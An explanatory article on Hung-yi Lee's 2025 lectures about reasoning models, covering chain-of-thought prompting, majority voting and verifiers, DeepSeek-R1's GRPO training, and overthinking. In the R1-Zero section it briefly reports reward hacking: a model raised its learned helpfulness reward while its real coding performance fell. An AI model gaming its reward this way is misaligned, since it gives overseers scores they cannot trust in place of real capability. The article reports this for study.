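# Hung-yi Lee's 2025 lectures on reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1

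## What does Lee mean by "deep thinking", and what can be done without training?

A language model is a program that answers questions by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long reasoning process before it answers. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, made reasoning models famous. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek made it possible to study this kind of model by publishing both DeepSeek-R1 and an account of its training. Chatbot makers market the long reasoning process as "deep thinking" (深度思考).

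Hung-yi Lee (李宏毅), a professor of electrical engineering at National Taiwan University, uses the same name. He teaches machine learning in Mandarin and puts his slides and recordings online. MLNLP-World's *MachineLearning2025Spring--Notes* (2025), a volunteer write-up, lists twelve recordings from the spring 2025 course, each between half an hour and two hours long. The university's page for *Machine Learning 2025 Spring* (2025) lists a class on 25 April about where AI's ability to reason comes from, and slides for 2 May on evaluating reasoning and keeping it short. The page for *Machine Learning 2026 Spring* (2026) lists AI agents, faster inference, and models that correct and improve themselves, along with a homework on test-time scaling.

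By deep thinking, Lee means that a model writes out a reasoning process before giving its answer. The slides for 2 May, *別讓「推理」大型語言模型想太多* (2025), whose title warns against letting "reasoning" models (the quotation marks are Lee's) think too much, show an input, then a block labelled "Reasoning Process", then the answer. Asked for 17 × 24, an ordinary model may write only 408. A reasoning model may first write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, add the two, and check the result by computing 240 + 168. On a harder problem the block can run to thousands of tokens, including false starts and backtracking. The definition does not require the written steps to be a true account of how the model reached its answer.

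### One token at a time

Lee's *一堂課搞懂生成式人工智慧的原理* (2025), the opening lecture of a course from the following autumn, describes text generation as a word-chain game. Given the question "Which is Taiwan's highest mountain?", the model outputs one character, 玉. The program appends that character to the question and runs the model again, and this time the model outputs 山. The answer is now 玉山, the name of the mountain, and on the next run the model outputs a marker that ends the answer.

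Each run produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the program picks the next token at random according to those probabilities. In Lee's example, 人工 ("artificial") continues with 智 (the start of "intelligence") half the time and with 呼 (the start of "respiration") a fifth of the time. The same question can therefore get a different reply each time. The reply about the mountain may open with 玉, 是 ("it is"), or 答 ("the answer") and still name the same mountain. Lee adds that the reply is unlikely to be "sandwich", because the first character of that word has a very low probability after that question. Several of the methods described below that need no training consist of repeating this random selection.

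Written steps help because a model does a fixed amount of work per token. Lee presents the model as a function with a very large number of parameters, the numbers that training sets. Each run produces one token and takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, so a model with ten billion parameters uses about twenty billion operations for the next token, whether the question is 2 + 2 or a mathematics olympiad problem. Besides the computation used to read the question, a model that gives a one-token answer immediately has one run to find it, and writing 300 tokens of working first adds 300 more runs.

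The extra runs also build on each other. A single run passes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can perform in sequence. But the written text serves as working memory. Once the model has written "340", that number is part of the input to every later run, so the model doesn't have to compute it again.

In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) studied graph connectivity, the task of telling whether a path of links joins two points in a network. They proved that for some hard families of graphs, one long chain of thought has an exponential advantage over many short ones. Experiments with small models trained for the task and with large reasoning models agreed with the theory. Intuitively, a path has to be followed one step at a time, so a hundred attempts that each stop after five steps cannot replace one attempt of five hundred steps. The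 graphs were chosen to bring out this effect, so an exponential gain is unlikely on school arithmetic.

Inference-time compute, also called test-time compute, is the computation a model uses while answering rather than during training. A user can increase it by having the model generate a longer chain of thought or more chains.

### Four routes

Lee's slides of 2 May list four ways to make a model reason:

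- a stronger chain of thought (更強的思維鏈), where a chain of thought is the set of intermediate steps that a model writes between question and answer;
- a workflow for inference, which people design and impose on the model (給模型推論工作流程);
- teaching the model the reasoning process, or imitation learning (教模型推理過程);
- learning to reason from outcomes, or reinforcement learning (以結果為導向學習推理).

Imitation learning and reinforcement learning change the model's parameters. Anyone with access to a finished model can use prompts and workflows, because these don't change its parameters. The division isn't strict, though, since a workflow often relies on a second model trained to judge answers.

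An anonymous outline in Chinese, *大语言模型如何进行思考(Reasoning)?* (2025), has nearly the same headings and lists methods under them. Under chain of thought, it lists worked examples, the phrase "Let's think step by step", and detailed instructions on how to think. Under workflows, it lists majority voting, selection by confidence, and selection by a second model.

### Prompting for steps

The oldest way to get a model to write out its reasoning steps is few-shot prompting, in which the user puts several questions with worked solutions before the real question. A model continues text with what is likely to come next, so after eight worked solutions it will probably write a ninth. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters,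 solved 17.9% of them when the examples included only answers and 56.9% when they also included the working. Much smaller models gained little or nothing, and wrote fluent chains of reasoning that did not make sense.

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples and added the sentence "Let's think step by step". This sentence raised the score of an OpenAI model of the time from 10.4% to 40.7% on the same collection. The gain suggests that the model had already learned the ability from texts in which people show their working, and that the prompt only made such text more likely.

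The instruction to think "step by step" doesn't specify what a step should be. For example, a chain of thought can determine whether a row of forty opening and closing brackets matches up by keeping a running count from one bracket to the next, but describing the row in prose, even step by step, won't solve the task. The user can therefore tell the model how to proceed, for example to restate the problem, plan, carry out the plan, test the result by another method, and go back if the test fails. The outline lists this under long chains as supervised chain of thought. It requires the user to know a good procedure and the model to be capable enough to follow it for hundreds of tokens.

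Asking a model to think step by step is much less useful than it used to be. According to *Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, at the start of 2025 models reasoned in steps only when asked, and most new ones now do so by default. This slightly oversimplifies the change, since o1 was already out. In *Prompting Science Report 2*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested how much asking for step-by-step thinking still helps models that reason anyway. They found marginal gains in accuracy, if any, and noticeably longer waits.

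### Many attempts and a way to choose

A workflow is an ordinary program that calls the model. The simplest one asks the same question several times, discards the reasoning, and returns the most frequent final answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, found that this majority vote raised accuracy on GSM8K by 17.9 percentage points over a single chain of thought. Voting works because different correct lines of reasoning end in the same answer, while mistakes tend to end in different ones.

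When a question has two possible answers, majority voting amplifies whichever one the model is more likely to give, as a small calculation (not Lee's) shows. If each sample is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others, then three votes give the right answer 64.8% of the time. This is the chance that all three samples are right (0.6³ = 0.216) plus the chance that exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432). Five votes raise it to 68.3%. But if each sample is right only 40% of the time, three votes give 35.2%, which is worse than asking once.

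The independence assumption fails in practice. Suppose a model scores 60% on an exam because it always gets six questions in ten right and always makes the same mistake on the other four. Its score stays at 60% no matter how many votes it gets. In a milder case, half of the questions have a success rate of 80% and half have 40%. The average is still 60%, but three votes raise the easy half to 89.6% and lower the hard half to 35.2%, for a total of 62.4% instead of the 64.8% expected if every question had a 60% success rate. Each answer is sampled with fresh randomness, but all the answers come from the same model, with whatever misconception it has about the question, so their errors cluster.

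Voting works worst when there are only two possible answers. When the answer can be any number, a correct answer that appears in 40% of the samples wins easily if the other 60% are spread over a dozen values. But voting requires answers that a program can compare, and no two essays or proofs will match word for word. When voting is unreliable, a program can use confidence instead, choosing the reasoning chain whose final answer the model produced with the highest probability.

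Best-of-N replaces the vote with a verifier, a program or model that checks or scores candidate answers. The method draws N samples and keeps the one the verifier scores highest, so a single right sample is enough if the verifier recognises it. With a perfect verifier, the chance of success is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, where p is the chance that one sample is right. For p = 0.4 and N = 3, this is 78.4%, compared with 35.2% for a vote.

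Some verifiers are perfect or nearly perfect, such as test suites for programs and proof checkers for formal proofs. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had a model try to repair faults in real software and used tests to check each repair. The model fixed 15.9% of the faults in one attempt and 56% in at least one of 250 attempts. In areas with no automatic checker, they found that voting and learned verifiers stopped improving after several hundred samples, although correct answers kept appearing among the candidates.

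Sampling too many candidates can also lower accuracy when a learned verifier chooses among them. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), who introduced GSM8K in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained a model to score solutions and found that accuracy rose up to about 400 candidates and then fell. More candidates make it more likely that one contains an error the verifier misses.

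A verifier can also check each step of the reasoning. According to City University of Hong Kong's course slides (2026), a lucky guess can earn a reward based only on the final answer, while a process reward model grades every intermediate step and catches flaws early. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of choosing among 1,860 sampled solutions to each competition mathematics problem. Majority voting solved 69.6% of the problems, a verifier trained on final answers 72.4%, and a process reward model 78.2%.

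Step scores make search possible. In beam search, the program generates several versions of the first step, keeps the ones with the best scores, generates several continuations of each, and repeats this until a chain reaches an answer. Suppose a problem has ten steps, and the model gets each one right nine times in ten. A whole chain succeeds 35% of the time, and at least one of three whole chains succeeds 72% of the time. If the program can instead try each step up to three times, with a perfect check after each try, it succeeds 99% of the time and still writes at most thirty steps. That result depends on the check being perfect. A process reward model may reject a sound but unusual step, and so discard the only chain that would have reached the right answer.

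The easiest way to check an answer is to ask the same model to look again. Lee returned to this in his 2026 slides, *Self Correction*, which compare three follow-up instructions: do it again; you should be right, give the final answer; and are you sure, think again. The wording can change the outcome a good deal. Two numbers describe the effect: the confidence level is the share of right answers that stay right, and the critique score is the share of wrong answers that become right. To use invented figures, suppose a model starts with 60% of its answers right. If it keeps 90% of those and corrects 20% of the wrong ones, its accuracy rises to 62%. If it keeps only 85%, its accuracy falls to 59%.

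### What the extra computation buys

Early workflows mostly used the same amount of computation for every question. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Charlie Snell, Jaehoon Lee and colleagues (2024) asked how much a fixed amount of computation could achieve if a program chose the method to suit each question. They used a version of Google's PaLM 2 on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and sorted the problems into five levels by how often the model solved them unaided. They then tried two methods, search and revision. In search, a process reward model chose among sampled solutions or steps. In revision, the model wrote successive answers with its earlier attempts in view.

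The best method depended heavily on difficulty. A single line of revisions worked best on easy problems, and a mixture of revisions and fresh starts worked best on harder ones. Beam search beat best-of-N on problems of middling difficulty but did worse on easy problems with a large compute budget, because it found wrong chains that the verifier scored highly. No method helped much on the hardest problems. By choosing the method according to difficulty, Snell and colleagues used computation more than four times as efficiently as best-of-N; in one comparison, 16 samples did about as well as 64. At equal total computation, the small model with extra inference-time compute could also beat a model 14 times larger on problems that the small model already solved some of the time.

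These results need some qualification. Snell and colleagues drew 2,048 samples per problem to sort the problems, but did not count the compute this took. They also trained the process reward model and fine-tuned the language model to revise its answers, so their methods are only partly training-free. The study is also dated. OpenAI announced o1 a month later, and developers have since trained models to do much of the searching and revising themselves within one long chain of thought. The budget is now a setting, and TalTech's guest lecture *Reasoning in LLMs* lists five levels of reasoning effort for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from minimal to extra high.

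The lasting finding is that accuracy means little without the budget used to achieve it. Stanford University's *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, notes on a talk by the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, recommends showing benchmark scores together with the money, tokens, time and number of attempts they took.

The case for verifiers looks weaker when a majority vote gets the same amount of computation. In his 2026 slides, Lee asks whether verification is worthwhile under that condition and cites *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), which tested this. The verifiers were language models that wrote a critique of each solution, which takes about as much computation as writing another solution. At most practical compute budgets, the majority vote did better, and the verifiers needed up to eight times the computation to match it. Software tests take almost no computation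 by comparison, so this result is not an argument against best-of-N where such a checker exists.

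## How does training make a model reason, as in DeepSeek-R1?

Training can make a model write a long chain of thought without special instructions or an outside program. To make R1, DeepSeek alternated between imitation learning and reinforcement learning.

### Learning from worked reasoning

During pretraining, a model learns to predict each next token in trillions of tokens of text. Imitation learning, usually called supervised fine-tuning, continues this training on chosen texts, each consisting of a question, worked reasoning and an answer. After enough examples, the model responds to a new question with the same kind of reasoning.

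People can write the examples, but this is slow. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also argues that human solutions often leave out the checking and reconsidering that a model needs to learn. Using a model's own output takes less work. In rejection sampling, a developer has a model answer each question several times, discards the wrong answers and trains on the rest. DeepSeek also discarded chains that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. Because the method selects mainly by the final answer, it can keep a chain that has a faulty step but reaches the correct answer.

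Distillation trains a model on examples from a stronger model. In his autumn 2025 slides at National Taiwan University, Lee lists some well-known cases with their costs. Training Sky-T1 on 17,000 answers from the reasoning model QwQ cost $450, and training s1 on 1,000 answers from Google's Gemini cost under $50. These figures exclude the cost of generating and cleaning the data.

DeepSeek distilled R1 into six smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, by fine-tuning them on about 800,000 examples. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American high-school mathematics competition, the distilled model with 7 billion parameters solved 55.5% of the problems and the one with 32 billion solved 72.6%. Distillation also produced a better model than applying reinforcement learning directly to the same 32-billion-parameter base.

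Lee illustrates a weakness of imitation with a request for help in doing something bad. The reference answer is 我不可以教你 ("I can't teach you"). Changing one character gives 我很可以教你 ("I certainly can teach you"), which reverses the meaning but matches every other character. Dropping the first character gives 不可以教你, which is still an acceptable refusal, but every character is now out of place. A token-by-token comparison therefore scores the harmful answer higher. Lee sums up the difference by saying that imitation evaluates only the process and reinforcement learning only the result.

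Another problem arises when developers teach a model to correct itself by training it on collected wrong answers, each paired with a correction. Training changes the model, so it then makes different mistakes, and Lee's 2026 slides at National Taiwan University show it failing on errors that were not in its training data. Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because the model learns from its own current answers.

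### Training R1-Zero on rewards alone

DeepSeek first tested how well a model could learn to reason through reinforcement learning without any worked examples. It trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way, starting from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which is a base model, meaning a model that has been pretrained but not fine-tuned. DeepSeek-V3-Base has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token.

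In each prompt, the researchers told the model to write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. They didn't ask for reflection or suggest a strategy, because they wanted to see what would develop without guidance. The model then wrote 16 responses to each question.

A program scored the responses by fixed rules. For mathematics problems, it gave 1 if the final answer matched a reference answer and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, it ran tests on the code. Responses earned a separate reward for following the required format. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training questions because their correctness is hard to check automatically.

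DeepSeek avoided learned reward models at this stage because a model in training can find and exploit their errors, which is known as reward hacking. In one example from the paper, a model was trained with a learned reward for helpfulness, and the reward kept rising while the model's performance on programming contests fell.

The update used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It compares each response with the others to the same question and gives it an advantage:

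advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four responses earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The right response gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the right response more probable and those of the wrong responses less probable.

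The rarest outcomes get the largest advantages, positive or negative. If only one of 16 responses is right, its advantage is 3.87, and each wrong response gets −0.26. If 15 are right, each gets 0.26, and the wrong one gets −3.87. When all 16 earn the same reward, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A question is therefore useful only if the model sometimes gets it right and sometimes fails.

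Two terms in the formula keep the model from changing too abruptly. The first is the ratio of a response's probability under the updated model to its probability when it was generated, capped at a set limit. With a limit of 1.2, for example, making a good response more than 20% more likely does not increase the formula's value any further. The second term penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference copy. DeepSeek periodically replaced that copy with the latest version, which let the model change a lot over thousands of updates.

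Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so if a response reaches the right answer after a pointless detour, training reinforces the detour too. Training favors useful habits only on average. Suppose (with invented figures) that eight of 16 responses recheck their work and four of those are right, while only two of the other eight are. The average advantage is then about +0.26 for responses that recheck and −0.26 for those that don't, so rechecking becomes more common although no rule rewards it.

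GRPO's main benefit is that it takes less computation than the older algorithm PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization). PPO usually trains a second model of similar size to predict the final reward from an unfinished response, which is hard when the model being trained to reason may later reverse what it has written. In DeepSeek's comparison on competition mathematics, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at a common default setting but almost as well after tuning. For R1-Zero, a rule-based program scored the attempts, and the group of attempts supplied only the standard of comparison. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) is therefore a little misleading when it describes GRPO as the model scoring its own attempts using estimates.

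DeepSeek estimates that training R1-Zero cost $202,000 and the whole project cost $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU hour. Neither figure includes pretraining the base model.

### Higher scores, longer answers and the "aha moment"

R1-Zero's reported AIME score depends on the version of the paper. In the January 2025 preprint, the version available when Lee lectured that April, the score rises from 15.6% at the start of training to 71.0%. In the version published in *Nature* in September 2025, it reaches 77.9%, about two more problems out of 30. R1 scores 79.8% in both versions. Nature Asia's press release gives the same scores as the *Nature* version. The preprint also reports 86.7% for R1-Zero with a majority vote over 64 samples, which shouldn't be compared with the single-answer scores.

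The gain from 15.6% to 77.9% overstates the improvement a user would see, because the starting figure is for a base model, which is poor at answering questions of any kind. DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat model built on the same base, scored 39.2%, and the improvement over that is still very large.

R1-Zero's responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training. The reward did not depend on length, so the responses presumably grew because longer reasoning more often led to a right answer.

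DeepSeek counted ten words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found five to seven times as many at the end of training as at the start. Since the responses had also become much longer, this count doesn't show that reflection took up a larger share of the text. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000.

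The preprint attributes the growth in response length to the model's own development rather than outside adjustments, but the later version reports that the researchers doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200. This change can't explain the earlier growth, but it may have contributed to the late surge in the model's use of "wait" and to the higher AIME score.

The "aha moment" comes from an intermediate version of R1-Zero. Asked for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, the model squares the equation twice and gets an unwieldy fourth-degree equation. It then writes: "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It returns to the original equation and starts again.

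DeepSeek's researchers present this as a sign that the right incentives are enough for a model to develop advanced strategies by itself. The example is famous but limited as evidence, because the new attempt begins by squaring both sides, as the first one did, and the printed extract ends before any answer. The extract shows that the model had come to interrupt and restart its work, but not that restarting helped here or that the habit appeared suddenly. Average accuracy over many problems is more convincing evidence. On the hardest of five levels of competition problems, it rose from about 55% to 90% during training.

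### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and often switched between languages. This could happen because a response earned the full reward for a correct answer in the right format, even if its reasoning was confusing. DeepSeek suggests that the mix of languages reflects the base model's training data, which was mostly Chinese and English.

DeepSeek therefore built R1 in four stages, starting again from the base model.

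1. **A readable start.** R1-Zero wrote several solutions to each of thousands of questions. The researchers kept those that were correct and legible, and had DeepSeek-V3 tidy them and translate the reasoning into the language of the question. Human annotators also rewrote and checked examples. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the base model on the result.
2. **Reinforcement learning on reasoning.** This repeated the R1-Zero method with an added reward for staying in one language.
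3. **Fine-tuning on a large collection.** The stage 2 model produced about 600,000 correct reasoning examples by rejection sampling. DeepSeek added about 200,000 others, on tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions.
4. **Reinforcement learning on all kinds of request.** Rule-based rewards continued for reasoning, and learned reward models judged helpfulness and harmlessness.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey later updated to cover R1, describes stage 3 as further training of the stage 2 model. DeepSeek reports that it went back and fine-tuned the base model instead. What the stage 2 model had learned therefore reached the final model only through the examples it had generated. The survey says learned rewards come late because reasoning is fragile at first and must be established before they are added. DeepSeek also limited the risk of reward hacking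 by using these rewards for only a few hundred steps.

The scores below come from the later version of *DeepSeek-R1*. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judging model rates the tested model's answers to general requests better than a reference model's.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| After stage 1 | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| After stage 2 | 74.0% | 55.8% |
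| After stage 3 | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| After stage 4 (R1) | 79.8% | 87.6% |

Most of what R1 gained over R1-Zero was usability. Training on the readable examples doubled the AlpacaEval score but lowered the AIME score by 19 points, which were recovered only over the next two stages. R1-Zero still scored higher than R1 on some tests, with 88.1% against 78.8% on a Chinese mathematics olympiad and 75.8% against 71.5% on graduate-level science questions. When DeepSeek tested the language reward on a smaller model, it kept the language consistent and left mathematics scores about the same, but slightly lowered coding scores.

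Stage 1 also gave R1 its personal tone. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, and DeepSeek chose examples in the first person because users find them more engaging. The researchers warn that this style can inspire unwarranted trust, and that it reflects their design choices, not human-like intelligence.

It is not known how closely o1 resembles R1. OpenAI has said that it used reinforcement learning, but according to TalTech's lecture, it hasn't disclosed the details, and most public technical knowledge of how such models work comes from R1. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, about the same as the 79.2% scored by OpenAI's December 2024 version of o1. R1's result shows that a model can reach that level without a process reward model or a search procedure, which other researchers had been trying in their attempts to match o1. The similar scores don't imply that OpenAI used the same methods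 for o1.

### Does reinforcement learning create the ability?

Lee's autumn 2025 slides compare a pretrained model to uncut jade (璞玉), which is already precious but needs carving. When asked for Taiwan's highest mountain, such a model may answer 玉山 (Yushan), but it may also continue with "Who can tell me?", a list of multiple-choice options, or a question about the second-highest mountain, since all of these follow such a question somewhere on the internet. According to Lee, the model already has some chance of giving the right answer, and fine-tuning and reinforcement learning make it more likely to do so. The slide cites the paper *Reasoning with Sampling: Your Base Model is Smarter Than You Think*.

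The slides also describe an experiment on recalling facts about people. Researchers pretrained a model on descriptions of many people, fine-tuned it on questions about half of them, and tested it on the other half. The model got 0% right when pretraining had included only one version of each person's description, and 96% when it had included several. The difference lay in the pretraining, so fine-tuning could only bring out what the model had already stored in a usable form. Reasoning is different from recalling facts, however, so whether the same is true of reasoning needs a separate test.

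*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared how well base models and versions trained by reinforcement learning did on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. It used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. The trained models scored higher when k was small, but the base models scored higher when k was large.

Training can make a model more reliable while reducing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a hypothetical base model solves problem A 40% of the time and problem B 5% of the time, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0%. With one attempt at each problem, the average success rate rises from 22.5% to 47.5%. With 100 attempts at each, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model still solves only A.

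The study also found that the base models could already produce the reasoning in the trained models' answers, but distillation could add reasoning patterns that the smaller model lacked. This fits DeepSeek's finding that its 32-billion-parameter model learned more from R1's examples than from its own trial and error.

Pass@k at large k has a weakness as a measure of reasoning because lucky guesses count. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one 63% of the time. Guessing is a much smaller problem in coding, where a program has to pass tests. Whether a rare success counts as an ability is also open to question. A base model that finds a proof once in 10,000 attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt succeeded. Raising the rate to one in two would be a real gain, even if nothing in the proof was new to the model.

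GRPO is probably limited by how often the model already succeeds, because the model learns nothing from a question when all 16 responses fail. If its success rate on a question is 1%, about 15% of groups contain at least one right answer; if the rate is one in 10,000, only about 0.16% do. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*, reinforcement learning for reasoning seems to have become workable only with base models from about 2024 on, which fits the idea that a model needs some success to build on.

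DeepSeek's researchers also conclude that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computation unlock it. R1-Zero's training used no worked examples, but its base model, V3-Base, had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning. Some of the web pages in V3-Base's training data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek says it did not add these on purpose.

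A small replication also suggests this. Junxian He (2025), of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, describes a project applying reinforcement learning to a base model with 7 billion parameters, using only 8,000 mathematics questions and their final answers. The method was effective and efficient, according to the project's report. Final answers to 8,000 questions teach very little about how to solve problems, so most of the skill must have come from pretraining or from the model's own attempts.

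The opposite view is that many small gains could add up to something new. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base when it follows a curriculum, which normally means moving from easier questions to harder ones in a planned order. This is plausible given how GRPO works. Practice on easier problems might raise the success rate on a harder one from one in 10,000 to one in 50. More than a quarter of groups would then contain a right answer to learn from. Repeating the process could lead to solutions that the base model would practically never have produced.

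On present evidence, R1-Zero's training is better described as drawing out abilities the base model already had than as creating new ones, provided that "drawing out" includes making rare successes reliable. To show that training created an ability, researchers would need to show the trained model solving problems that the base model fails even in many thousands of attempts, with answers too complex to guess.

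## Does longer reasoning give better answers?

Longer reasoning does not always give better answers. R1-Zero's scores and response length rose together during training, but this does not show that the added length improved the scores. Lee's lecture of 2 May 2025 was about overthinking, which means writing more reasoning than a question needs. Overthinking uses extra computation and sometimes gives worse results.

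### Separating length from difficulty

When a reasoning model answers many questions, its longest answers tend to be wrong more often. In his slides at National Taiwan University, Lee warns that this doesn't show that length causes the errors. Hard questions produce both longer reasoning and more mistakes, so longer answers would be wrong more often even if length had no effect.

Pooling answers to different questions can make longer reasoning look harmful even when it helps. Suppose answers to an easy question are right 90% of the time at 500 tokens and 95% at 1,000 tokens, while answers to a hard question are right 30% of the time at 8,000 tokens and 40% at 16,000. Longer reasoning helps on both questions, but when the answers are pooled, the short ones are at least 90% accurate and the long ones at most 40%.

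Comparing answers to the same question avoids this problem. Lee presents an experiment by Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), from *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*. They had each model answer every question five times and ranked the five answers by length. The shortest answers went into one group, the second-shortest into another, and so on. Every group covers the same questions, so question difficulty can't explain a difference between groups. The models were R1, three of its distilled versions, QwQ and LIMO, another open model. Three benchmarks covered mathematics and one, GPQA, covered graduate-level science.

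The longest answers were about twice as long as the shortest, but accuracy differed much less and did not rise consistently with length. It sometimes fell on the harder mathematics sets. Zeng and colleagues also looked at questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. The right answers were shorter on average than the wrong ones for every model and benchmark, and the gap was widest for the weaker models.

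The shortest answers are not always the most accurate. In *O1-Pruner*, Luo, Shen and colleagues (2025) sampled 512 solutions to each of 64 competition problems and sorted them into four intervals by length. Marco-o1's accuracy fell steadily from 81.1% in the shortest interval to 75.3% in the longest. QwQ's accuracy was lowest in the shortest interval, at 44.9%, and highest in the second shortest, at 49.9%.

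Comparing answers to the same question also doesn't show whether longer reasoning causes errors or results from them. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025) suggests two reasons why R1's very long answers are often wrong. R1 may start down a wrong path and keep trying until it gives up, in which case the error causes the length. Or it may find the right answer, wrongly reject it while checking, and end with another, in which case the extra reasoning causes the error.

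Zeng and colleagues came closer to a causal test by forcing models to continue. They deleted the final answer from a finished solution, added "Wait" or "Alternatively", and let the model go on, repeating this 40 times on AIME problems. QwQ and the smallest distilled model got steadily worse. The larger distilled models and LIMO improved at first and then fluctuated, so the later revisions wasted tokens. Revision turned a wrong answer into a right one less than 10% of the time, and the 32-billion-parameter distilled model kept its original wrong answer in 72% of cases. Models that continue on their own may do better, since the researchers added these words whether or not there was anything to reconsider.

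### A best length for each question

Marjanović and colleagues describe a "sweet spot", a range of lengths in which R1 is most accurate on a given problem. They drew 50 answers to each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems and divided them into five bins by length. On several problems, accuracy rose with length, reached a peak and then fell. Each bin held an average of ten answers, so the curve for any single problem was rough, but the average over all 30 problems had the same shape.

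Multiplication shows the effect of length more clearly because the experimenter can set the difficulty. R1 always multiplied numbers of up to six digits correctly, however long it reasoned, and almost always failed on numbers of more than twelve digits. At seven to eleven digits, its accuracy rose and then fell as its reasoning got longer, so length mattered only near the limit of what the model could do. In a preliminary check, the later models Qwen3 and gpt-oss also did best at an intermediate length. Lee's slides end with the proverb 過猶不及, which means that too much is as bad as too little.

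None of this counts against long reasoning itself, as Marjanović and colleagues point out. A model may well solve a problem with 10,000 tokens that it can't solve with 1,000. When Zeng and colleagues capped the length of answers to AIME problems, caps below about 16,000 tokens noticeably lowered accuracy, while higher caps improved it little.

How much long reasoning improves an answer depends mainly on the difficulty of the question. In *Towards Thinking-Optimal Scaling of Test-Time Compute for LLM Reasoning*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared the reasoning model QwQ with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model built on the same base. QwQ solved 45.3% of the competition problems in AIME 2024, and the chat model solved 16.7%. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, QwQ scored 95.2% with 761 tokens per answer, and the chat model scored 95.9% with 295.

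Making a finished model write longer answers is also different from training a model to use more tokens well. According to *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025), adding "Wait" gives inconsistent results because the model may switch back and forth between solutions. However, models such as R1, which learned to write at length during reinforcement learning, surpass their earlier best performance when they reason longer.

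Extra reasoning costs money even where it does no harm. Lee says the best engineers do the best they can within limited resources rather than making things perfect, and that the same goes for AI. When Marjanović and colleagues let R1 run freely, it wrote an average of 1,388 tokens per GSM8K problem, and a cap cut this by nearly half with little loss of accuracy. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, a million such questions would cost $13,880, and the cap would save almost $7,000. Computation also grows faster than length, because the model takes all the earlier text into account for each new token.

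### Writing fewer steps

Lee sorts the remedies under the same four routes that he uses for making a model reason. For chain of thought, his example is the prompt in *Chain of Draft* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), an instruction to think step by step but keep each step to five words at most, although nothing enforces this limit. The prompt also includes a few worked examples in this style. For a problem in which Jason had 20 lollipops, gave some away and has 12 left, the whole reasoning is "20 - x = 12; x = 20 - 12 = 8".

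On GSM8K, this reduced the average output of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, from 190 tokens to 40. Accuracy fell from 95.8% to 91.4%, which means the number of wrong answers doubled. The prompt also depends heavily on its worked examples. Without them, Claude scored 65.5%, hardly better than the 61.9% it got by answering immediately, while ordinary step-by-step prompting reached 90.4%. Models with fewer than about three billion parameters also lost more accuracy. Xu and colleagues suspect the reason is that such terse notes are rare in training data. They tested ordinary chat models, so the results may not apply to reasoning models, which have learned their own long style of reasoning.

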